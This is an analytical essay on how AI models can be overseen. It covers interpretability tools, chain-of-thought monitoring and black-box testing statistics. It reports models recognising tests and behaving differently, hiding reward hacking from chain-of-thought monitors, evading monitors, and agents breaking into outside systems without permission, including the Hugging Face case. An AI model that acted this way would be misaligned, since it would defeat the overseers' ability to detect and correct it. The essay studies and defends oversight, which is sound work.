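The NLA's descriptions helped researchers investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and the researchers came to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but not the reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

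Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters to any overseer who relies on testing, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in ordinary use. They checked 50 tokens from each transcript. In ordinary coding sessions, the NLA indicated awareness in 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness, and generally fell or stayed level when they made the tests more realistic. They warn that the measure is good only for comparisons, so a reading of 20 per cent does not mean that the model recognises the test 20 per cent of the time.

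NLA descriptions also contain invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The reconstruction score is little help in judging a single claim, because although deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, the difference is noisy. Researchers can catch an invented detail about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check on claims about the model's intentions, which are what an overseer would most like to know.

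Invention is a worse problem with oracles, because the question suggests an answer. If an investigator asks whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle may just guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move an oracle's score by 10 per cent in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tried four changes to the training to reduce invented and vague answers. The changes made the oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that began failing to report particular concepts after further training.

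A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

### Less ambitious aims

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break a model down into understandable parts and explain how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such translation tools in production. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*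 (2026) points out that any monitor that reads text can also read the tools' output, which makes these monitors easy to set up. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The team considers the work urgent partly because models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what they do, and partly because Anthropic needs to explain specific incidents of misconduct by its models. Both reasons also apply to an outside overseer, so the change of direction is welcome. But it means that Anthropic's main goal is no longer the complete explanation that would settle an overseer's hardest questions.

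Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team judged that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting over long periods in complex environments. Henry (2026) quotes that judgement in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post about a real case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The investigators could not even send questions to the main model involved.

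### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin would avoid most of these difficulties by not using opaque models for important decisions. In 2019 she argued that for records with meaningful entries, such as age or number of convictions, a simple model is usually as accurate as a complicated one. Her best-known example predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences at any age. On data from Florida these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Loomis and his lawyer could have read them and argued about them.

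The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton put the opposing case in 2020, asking whether a cancer patient should be free to choose an AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent of patients but cannot explain itself over a human surgeon who can explain but cures 80 per cent. Rudin had already objected that such examples assume the accurate system has to be the opaque one. The evidence favours her on credit and sentencing, and a regulator could reasonably ask a lender to show that a readable model would have done worse. Her objection is weaker for systems that hold conversations or write programs, because no short list of rules can do either.

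OpenAI has measured the trade-offs of making language models easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes small models trained on Python code, with most of their weights forced to zero during training. In the sparsest model, about 1 weight in 1,000 is not zero. The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while preserving performance. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the part that remained in an ordinary model of equal ability.

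The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies the type to the end of the text. If the researchers delete just this circuit, the model can no longer do the task.

The researchers also used a circuit to predict a mistake. The model chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that in a very long list the average would shrink until the model could no longer detect the nesting. The model failed as they predicted, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Of the results in this section, this one is the closest to how an engineer reads a design and finds a fault before it happens.

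But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of the same ability. OpenAI's researchers expect that sparse models will never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones and consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way. Even in the small models, a researcher needed about a day to work out each of three circuits. The researchers have also tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one to help interpret the ordinary model, but the results are preliminary.

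*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. So the method works at small scale, and the obstacle to using it at larger scale is the resources it requires.

### What an auditor could sign

An auditor who signs a statement needs to know how often statements of that kind are wrong. The statements and figures below are invented, except for the statement about quotation marks, which is based on OpenAI's experiments with sparse models.

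| Statement | Could an auditor sign it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the postcode reversed 12 of these 500 credit decisions. | Yes | The auditor can run the model on both versions of each application. |
| This probe caught 90 per cent of the cheating in the test set, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest work. | Yes, for work like that in the test set | Somebody has labelled the right answers. |
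| The model registered that it was facing a test. | Only if a second method agrees | NLA descriptions contain inventions. |
| This circuit closes quotation marks. | Yes, for the small sparse model | Deleting the circuit destroys the ability. |
| The model has no hidden aim and never uses ethnic origin. | No | Every tool can miss things. |

The last statement is the one a regulator would most like to have, but the evaluation-awareness study gives reason to be cautious about it. In one scenario testing whether a model will resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it in writing. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from responses of several thousand and mostly missed the passage where the model stated it. The NLA did not detect awareness even in the tokens next to that passage. If a tool can miss something written in the transcript, its failure to detect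 something unwritten is only weak evidence that it is absent.

An auditor can use interpretability tools to find problems and can often support those findings with other evidence, as with the faulty Russian training examples. A clean result shows only that a specific tool found nothing in the specific activations it was applied to.

### Who can check the tool

Most of these tools need the model's weights or activations, so often only the company under audit can build them. The NLA for Claude started as a copy of Claude, and Anthropic's staff trained it, chose where in the network to apply it and wrote the instructions for grading its output. These choices can determine the result. In an experiment on a model with a planted hidden objective, the central idea behind the objective appeared in the output of an NLA trained near the middle of the network, but not in the output of one trained two-thirds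 of the way through. A company that chose the later layer, even with no intent to hide anything, could report that it had looked and found no such idea.

Outsiders can check the methods in public. Anthropic released its code and trained NLAs for several openly available models, Bauer and colleagues published a set of tests for oracles, and anyone can repeat the comparison with random SAEs. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is one such check, which tested attribution graphs on a computation that researchers already understood. But a method that works on an open model may fail on a closed one, and a monitor in production also depends on thresholds and settings that only the company can see.

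To validate the tool itself, an outsider would need white-box access, which is permission to examine and run experiments on the model's weights and activations. The outsider could then plant behaviours that the tool's builders do not know about, count how many the tool finds, and run the tool on ordinary models to count false alarms. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside a company should test claims that its tools work, including the claim that its monitors would detect an AI system operating out of control. Such tests are needed because the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

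Few organisations could act as validators, and some of them may not stay independent. Goodfire has the skills, but The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with the company about a possible acquisition or partnership. A validator that has been bought by the developer, or hopes to be, is no longer independent. The research organisation Transluce aims to reduce dependence on developers' own tools. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes its plan to train a separate model on many experiments so that it can answer questions such as whether another model has a hidden objective. Transluce would still have to show that the answers are right, and it would need the developer's permission to run the experiments on a secret model.

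## Reading a model's written reasoning, and why it is getting harder

Most interpretability tools need a model's weights or activations, which few outsiders get, but a reasoning model's chain of thought is written in words. An overseer who obtains it can read it or use another language model to search it for signs of misconduct. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought, according to one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who is quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a blog post about a newer OpenAI model.

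### Why hard tasks leave a written trail

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each pass through them produces one token. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only if the model outputs it as a token, which becomes input to the next pass.

Suppose a model has four layers, each of which can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 12 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The first pass completes four steps, and the model has to write down the intermediate result so that the second pass can read it and continue. The second pass does four more steps and writes down another result, which the third pass uses to produce the answer. Real models have many more layers and their steps are less tidy, but they also can't fit a long enough chain of dependent steps into one pass.

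*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) bases a case for oversight on this limit. The position paper, written by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AISI and several research groups, argues that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. It also argues that people can normally understand the text, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do. The worst things an AI system might do, such as secretly copying its own weights out of the company, probably take a lot of planning. If so, a model would have to write some of the plan down to do them.

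Models also write down reasoning when they do not need to do so to complete a task. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. This habit has helped researchers catch a good deal of misconduct, but it is a weaker basis for oversight than reasoning that models must write down to complete a task, because training could remove the habit without making the model worse at its tasks. Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much of monitoring's success so far was due to habit.

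The paper asked developers to create standard tests of how readable and informative chains of thought are, to publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests, risks and safeguards), and to consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a developer whose model had become harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier saved version. The paper could not compel anyone to comply, though under the EU's code of practice developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

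### Why the text can mislead

Reasoning models learn mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted to make rewarded results more likely. The reward usually depends on the final answer, so the chain of thought only has to help the model reach it. If a lending model refuses an applicant partly because of her postcode, it gets the same reward whether or not its written reasoning mentions the postcode. Its activations may also determine the refusal before it writes an acceptable justification.

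Even when a task requires a model to reason in writing, the written part may be harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

An overseer can still learn a lot from an incomplete account of a model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, proposes judging a chain of thought by its monitorability, or how well an observer can use it to identify particular facts about the model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. The study tests whether a reader of the chain of thought can tell when a change to the task affected the answer, tell which method the model used, and predict a property of the result, such as a security flaw in a program. Monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only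 the model's actions. Leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer chains of thought tended to reveal more.

Developers can make a model's reasoning less useful for monitoring by rewarding the model for how that reasoning looks. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google reported measuring this effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during training, while words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the chain of thought was not visible in training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. A regulator who read only the reasoning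 from the first run would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward is sensible, but training on answers alone can still make the reasoning less revealing. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. And because the reasoning comes before the answer, harmless-looking reasoning can make a harmless-looking answer more likely, so the reward reinforces both. Reinforcement learning sometimes improves monitorability early in training, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that this depended strongly on the training data. An auditor therefore still needs test results even when a company says it never trains on chains of thought.

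### How far models can control what they write

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported reassuring results from a test of whether models can shape their written reasoning on demand. A model that can't do this would probably also have trouble hiding its reasoning from a monitor. The researchers built more than 13,000 tasks from five established benchmarks, which cover science, general knowledge, programming and the use of software tools. To each problem they added one instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

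Across 13 models, scores for following instructions about their reasoning ranged from 0.1 to 15.4 per cent. The models were much better at following instructions about their answers. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5 per cent of the time with instructions such as reasoning about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

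Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell with reinforcement learning. One small open model's score dropped more than tenfold as it trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time, and promised to report controllability in system cards from GPT-5.4 Thinking onwards.

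The test is indirect, because writing in lowercase is a different skill from concealing a plan, and the models were following a user's instruction rather than pursuing their own aim. OpenAI acknowledged both points and said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception. Cheng reported in October 2026 that it had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody noticed this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

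### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on an unnamed person who knew about the model's development. A model with recurrent depth runs the same text through some of its layers more than once before producing a token. In the example with four layers and 12 steps, running the layers twice completes eight steps per pass, so the model needs one written note instead of two. Running them three times completes all 12 steps in one pass, so the model needs no notes.

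*Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) warned that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line. Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far, but added that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited. About four hours after the story broke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper, replied publicly that the reporting was confused. On 6 September he gave a fuller account in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), which confirmed that monitoring was becoming less dependable but gave reasons other than a change of architecture.

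| Claim | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring chains of thought | Pachocki | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Astra controls its chain of thought far better than earlier OpenAI models | OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Astra's computation is within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023 | The chief scientist's reply, quoted in the same post | OpenAI's statement, which the public cannot check |
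| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information | Reported; the post treats it as settled |
| Recurrent depth caused much of the decline | Critics | Disputed by OpenAI |
| Astra does its reasoning entirely in its activations | Early online reactions | Denied by OpenAI |

Some of the critics withdrew their harshest comments after the reply about depth. But OpenAI's own system card is worrying even without the disputed claims. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read only its chain of thought, though monitors that also saw its actions remained much more reliable. OpenAI warns in the card that a similar decline in future generations would soon leave it significantly less confident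 of detecting many forms of misconduct with its present monitors. It said it would not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate that its models are aligned, but it did not specify the limit.

AISI tested how much mathematics Astra could do without a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that it could solve problems that take a person about 30 minutes, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes expected from its general ability. The 30-minute figure may be too high, because Astra might have seen some of the test problems in training. AISI also had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well Astra can be monitored when working as an agent.

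Pachocki offers three explanations for the decline in monitorability. First, models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models more capable before they write anything down. If he is right, OpenAI cannot restore monitorability by giving up a single technique.

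*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that general progress fully explains the decline, because the drop was larger than earlier trends implied. It also notes that OpenAI found in March that controllability fell with reinforcement learning. Tomek Korbak, who worked on that study, said that Astra's controllability rose during that stage, unlike that of previous models. Something had therefore changed, but there is too little public evidence to say what. Possible causes include recurrent depth and accidental training on the chain of thought, which the post says had already happened at Anthropic.

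Outsiders had no obvious way to settle any of this. Dean W. Ball, a policy specialist who has joined OpenAI, compared the episode to arguing about a listed company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. The comparison is fair, and it also applies to OpenAI's reassurance about depth. An independent expert with access to the design could have checked that statement without publishing the design.

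### Why better base models write less down

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), dated 10 November, examined the causes more broadly, covering pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models. The researchers tracked controllability and no-chain-of-thought capability, which is how well a model performs when it has to answer immediately, without written reasoning. A model that performs well this way can leave more out of its text, and high controllability lets it shape more of what it does write.

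The study links no-chain-of-thought capability to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

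People often write down results without showing the steps behind them. An invoice may list 17 boxes at €24 each and then a total of €408. To give "408" a high probability, a model has to do the multiplication in a single pass, because the text doesn't include the intermediate steps. Pretraining rewards every improvement in this ability. This plausibly explains why base models (those that have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning) can do more without a chain of thought when their perplexity is lower.

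OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The reinforcement learning finding seems to contradict the one from March, but the earlier result came from a small model trained only on mathematics, so the effect may depend on the model and the training tasks. Overseers can no longer rely on more reinforcement learning to keep controllability low.

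The researchers call both quantities imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could answer at once may still write out its reasoning, and a model that can write in lowercase on request may never hide anything. A model could also score low on both and still omit a fact an overseer needs. The researchers still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale up to more intelligent systems. OpenAI's own safety case relies on such monitoring, so the company has little to gain from this conclusion, which makes it more credible.

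UK AISI, a government body, has reached a similar view from its own tests. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and a literature review to describe how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. AISI then tracked the properties that make models monitorable in the tests it runs before companies release new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported on 2 December that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) adds that this threatens the ability to understand an incident afterwards as well as the ability to stop one.

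Developers could become more transparent with little effort by publishing data on perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released perplexity scores. OpenAI has also published how its scores relate to the length of task its models can complete without written reasoning, and draganover asks every leading developer to do the same.

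Perplexity figures would give overseers an early warning, because a developer knows a base model's perplexity before the later stages of training begin. A regulator who knew how perplexity relates to a model's ability to work without written reasoning could estimate that ability in a coming model and ask for extra tests before its release. Disclosing the figure would also reveal little about how the company built the model. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens, so companies would have to agree on a common method before anyone could compare their figures. A low perplexity would show that a model can do without written reasoning, but not whether it conceals anything.

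### Training a model to be easier to monitor

The decline may be partly reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. They did not reward the model for satisfying a monitor, since this can teach it to hide things from that monitor. Instead, the model attempts the same prompt several times, and each attempt earns

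reward = log(probability of the output given its own chain of thought) − log(average probability of that output given each of the chains)

The full formula also divides by the length of the output. Suppose there are two attempts, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, and the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.47. If the first chain of thought were padding that fitted either output equally well, the two probabilities would be equal and the reward would be 0.

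To make the method safer, training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so the model cannot score well by improving the ones that were already good. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, training could turn ordinary phrases into a private code that predicted the output perfectly but meant nothing to a human reader.

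The researchers tried this on models whose chains of thought had deteriorated in different ways. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model that they had trained to reason more briefly. A language model rated its chains of thought for completeness and clarity on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the training for brevity had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new stage recovered 56 per cent of that loss, raising the average to about 3.66, and kept 80 per cent of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 per cent of the loss.

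Another experiment used a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without mentioning it in its reasoning. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating before the new stage and 37.4 per cent afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised detection to only 3.9 per cent, so length explains little of the gain.

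These results show that developers can aim for monitorability directly instead of leaving it as a by-product of other choices, but the monitor still missed more than three-fifths of the cheating. The small model is also far less capable than Astra. The method makes the written text more informative, but it does not remove a model's ability to reason in its activations, an ability that grows as perplexity falls. Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its chain of thought.

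Developers could also accept a less efficient model. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability, but it costs more to run. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that a developer might turn down a small gain in capability if it would make the chain of thought much less legible, though this is harder to do when competitors accept the gain.

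### What outsiders get to read

All of these methods require access to the chain of thought, but outsiders often get a summary or nothing. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) note in *CoT-Proxy* that the strongest closed models' chains of thought are hidden, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna returns summaries of its reasoning to the programs that use it. A summary can leave out the sentence an investigator needs without the investigator being able to tell.

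According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid the chain of thought in its first reasoning product mainly to protect it from pressure to make it presentable. If users could read every rough or offensive thought, the company would face complaints and legal risks, and would be tempted to train the model to write more acceptable reasoning. That reasoning would be less useful to monitors. Korbak and colleagues saw the same danger and made no recommendation on whether to show chains of thought to users.

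A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their models on the text, but hiding it gives limited protection. Kopiczko and colleagues trained a small open model only on GPT-5.6 Luna's visible outputs and summaries, and raised its success rate on a set of everyday computer tasks from 7 to 48 per cent.

Neither reason justifies withholding the raw text from everyone outside the company. An assessor or regulator bound by confidentiality can read it without creating public pressure or helping a competitor. Secrecy also makes the measurements harder to check. OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning, because it does not consider the mode worthwhile. Independent researchers therefore cannot repeat AISI's test or find out whether contamination inflated the result.

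Access to a model's written reasoning also affects who can be held responsible after an incident. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. They begin with incidents in 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to outside computer systems without permission.

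Logs of an agent's actions can show that it entered a system, but they may not show whether it misread the limits of its task or recognised them and carried on, because the commands could be the same either way. The difference affects what the developer should have foreseen and what it has to fix. A court can order a company to hand over the model's chain of thought, but that will not include any reasoning the model didn't write down.

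## What testing from the outside can and cannot establish

Overseers can also judge a model by what it does, without examining how it works or what it writes for itself. They give it inputs, compare its outputs with correct answers or a stated rule, and count the failures. This requires only black-box access, permission to send inputs and see outputs. If such tests were good enough, overseers could accept a model that nobody can interpret.

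### Medicines that nobody could explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that careful testing matters more than explanation in fields where people understand the causes poorly. He used the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know the relevant causes well, but medical theories are less dependable. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed as much tissue as they could, believing this made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed that it did not. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit offsets the extra errors.

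Human decision-makers are opaque too. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) recounts the argument that people often mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, so doctors need not worry more about an opaque program than about an opaque colleague. The argument has some merit, but a model used in a hundred hospitals makes the same mistake in all of them, unlike a hundred doctors, who have different blind spots.

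Hatherley and his co-authors reject London's conclusion because a system that is accurate in tests may not make patients healthier. Experts tend to ignore an algorithm's advice when they find the algorithm opaque or have seen it make even small mistakes. Suppose an opaque system is right 95 per cent of the time, but doctors follow it in only 60 per cent of cases and otherwise rely on their own judgement, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If their choice to follow it has nothing to do with whether it is right, 89 per cent of their decisions will be correct. If they instead used a readable system that was right 92 per cent of the time, and followed it in 90 per cent of cases, almost 91 per cent of their decisions would be correct.

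London partly answers this objection by proposing trials that compare AI systems with standard care and measure what happens to patients. He also wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

In one well-known case, a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than competing models, but it ranked patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Hospitals were sending those patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. The network's forecast was correct under existing practice, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have put asthmatics in danger. Testing can justify using an opaque system for the job that the test covered. A test can cover the single job of a credit model, but not everything people ask of a chatbot.

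### The case for black-box tests

Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that auditors should always have at least black-box access, which they compare to permission to crash-test a car. The same training data and procedure can produce models that behave differently, so auditors can establish how a particular model behaves by testing the finished model, but not from documents about its training.

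Black-box tests also have practical advantages. They expose few trade secrets and little personal data. Auditors can run them before release and can try situations that have not yet arisen in real use. Because the tests do not depend on a model's design, auditors can apply one standard procedure to many models and keep using it after a developer changes its methods. Some tests do not need the developer's cooperation. The outside evaluator METR lists assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that it carried out in 2025 with no company involvement.

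Cen and Alur add that programs are easier to test than people. To check a firm's recruiters for discrimination, an auditor would have to gather them all, give them sample applications and hope that they did not behave better than usual. A hiring program can score thousands of applications in an afternoon. The results will match the system's behaviour in practice only if the company supplies the same version, with the same settings, that its customers use, so Cen and Alur go too far in saying that the match is guaranteed.

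Auditors also need a rule for deciding when a result is good enough. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, in effect since 2023, requires independent bias audits that compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The city's rules demand enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but leave key parts of that requirement undefined. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which anyone who wants to overturn the starting assumption bears the burden of proof, as with a legal presumption.

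### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The probability that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

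p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the test would have been more than 95 per cent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. The table does this for a service with 100 million uses a day.

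| Tests, all clean | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 100 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. Whether a company passes can therefore depend on what the law presumes. Suppose a law allows one failure in 1,000 and a company has run 100 clean tests. If the law presumes that the system complies, the company passes, because nobody has shown otherwise. If the law presumes that the system does not comply, the company needs about 3,000 clean tests.

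Drug-safety specialists call this formula the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators require it for estimating how common a side effect might be when no trial participant experienced one. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 100 of 10,000 test questions are in Polish, the limit for Polish speakers is 3 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent for the test as a whole.

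When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The first question applies to AI testing too. If the person or program grading the outputs notices only half of the failures, a test of n outputs that finds none still allows a failure rate of up to 6/n. Results also depend on what counts as a failure. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* first counted only harmful answers, then added cases where a model should have refused and did not, and then added gibberish, and the comparison between models changed with the definition.

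Small test sets also hide differences between good systems. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated how often several models got variations of simple maths problems wrong, using an evaluation size of one million. On one type of problem, the best of three models failed 0.0254 per cent of the time and the worst failed 0.0614 per cent of the time. On a test of 1,000 such questions, even the worst model would have a better than even chance of a perfect score.

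Running three million tests is feasible for short questions, but judging the results at one minute each would take a human reviewer 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Testers therefore look for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer runs. One approach is to make failures more common and extrapolate back to normal conditions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) checked such estimates against direct counts, including one of 8 failures in 100,000 runs. At that rate, a batch of 512 runs would have about a 4 per cent chance of containing a failure. The estimates become less certain the further they extrapolate.

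Another approach, described in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), is to pause a batch of unfinished responses at intervals and devote more of the remaining runs to copies of those that look most likely to end in failure. Each response carries a weight so that the extra copies don't inflate the estimated failure rate. The method is more efficient than plain repetition, but it uses the model's internal state to decide which responses look likely to fail, so a tester with only black-box access cannot run it.

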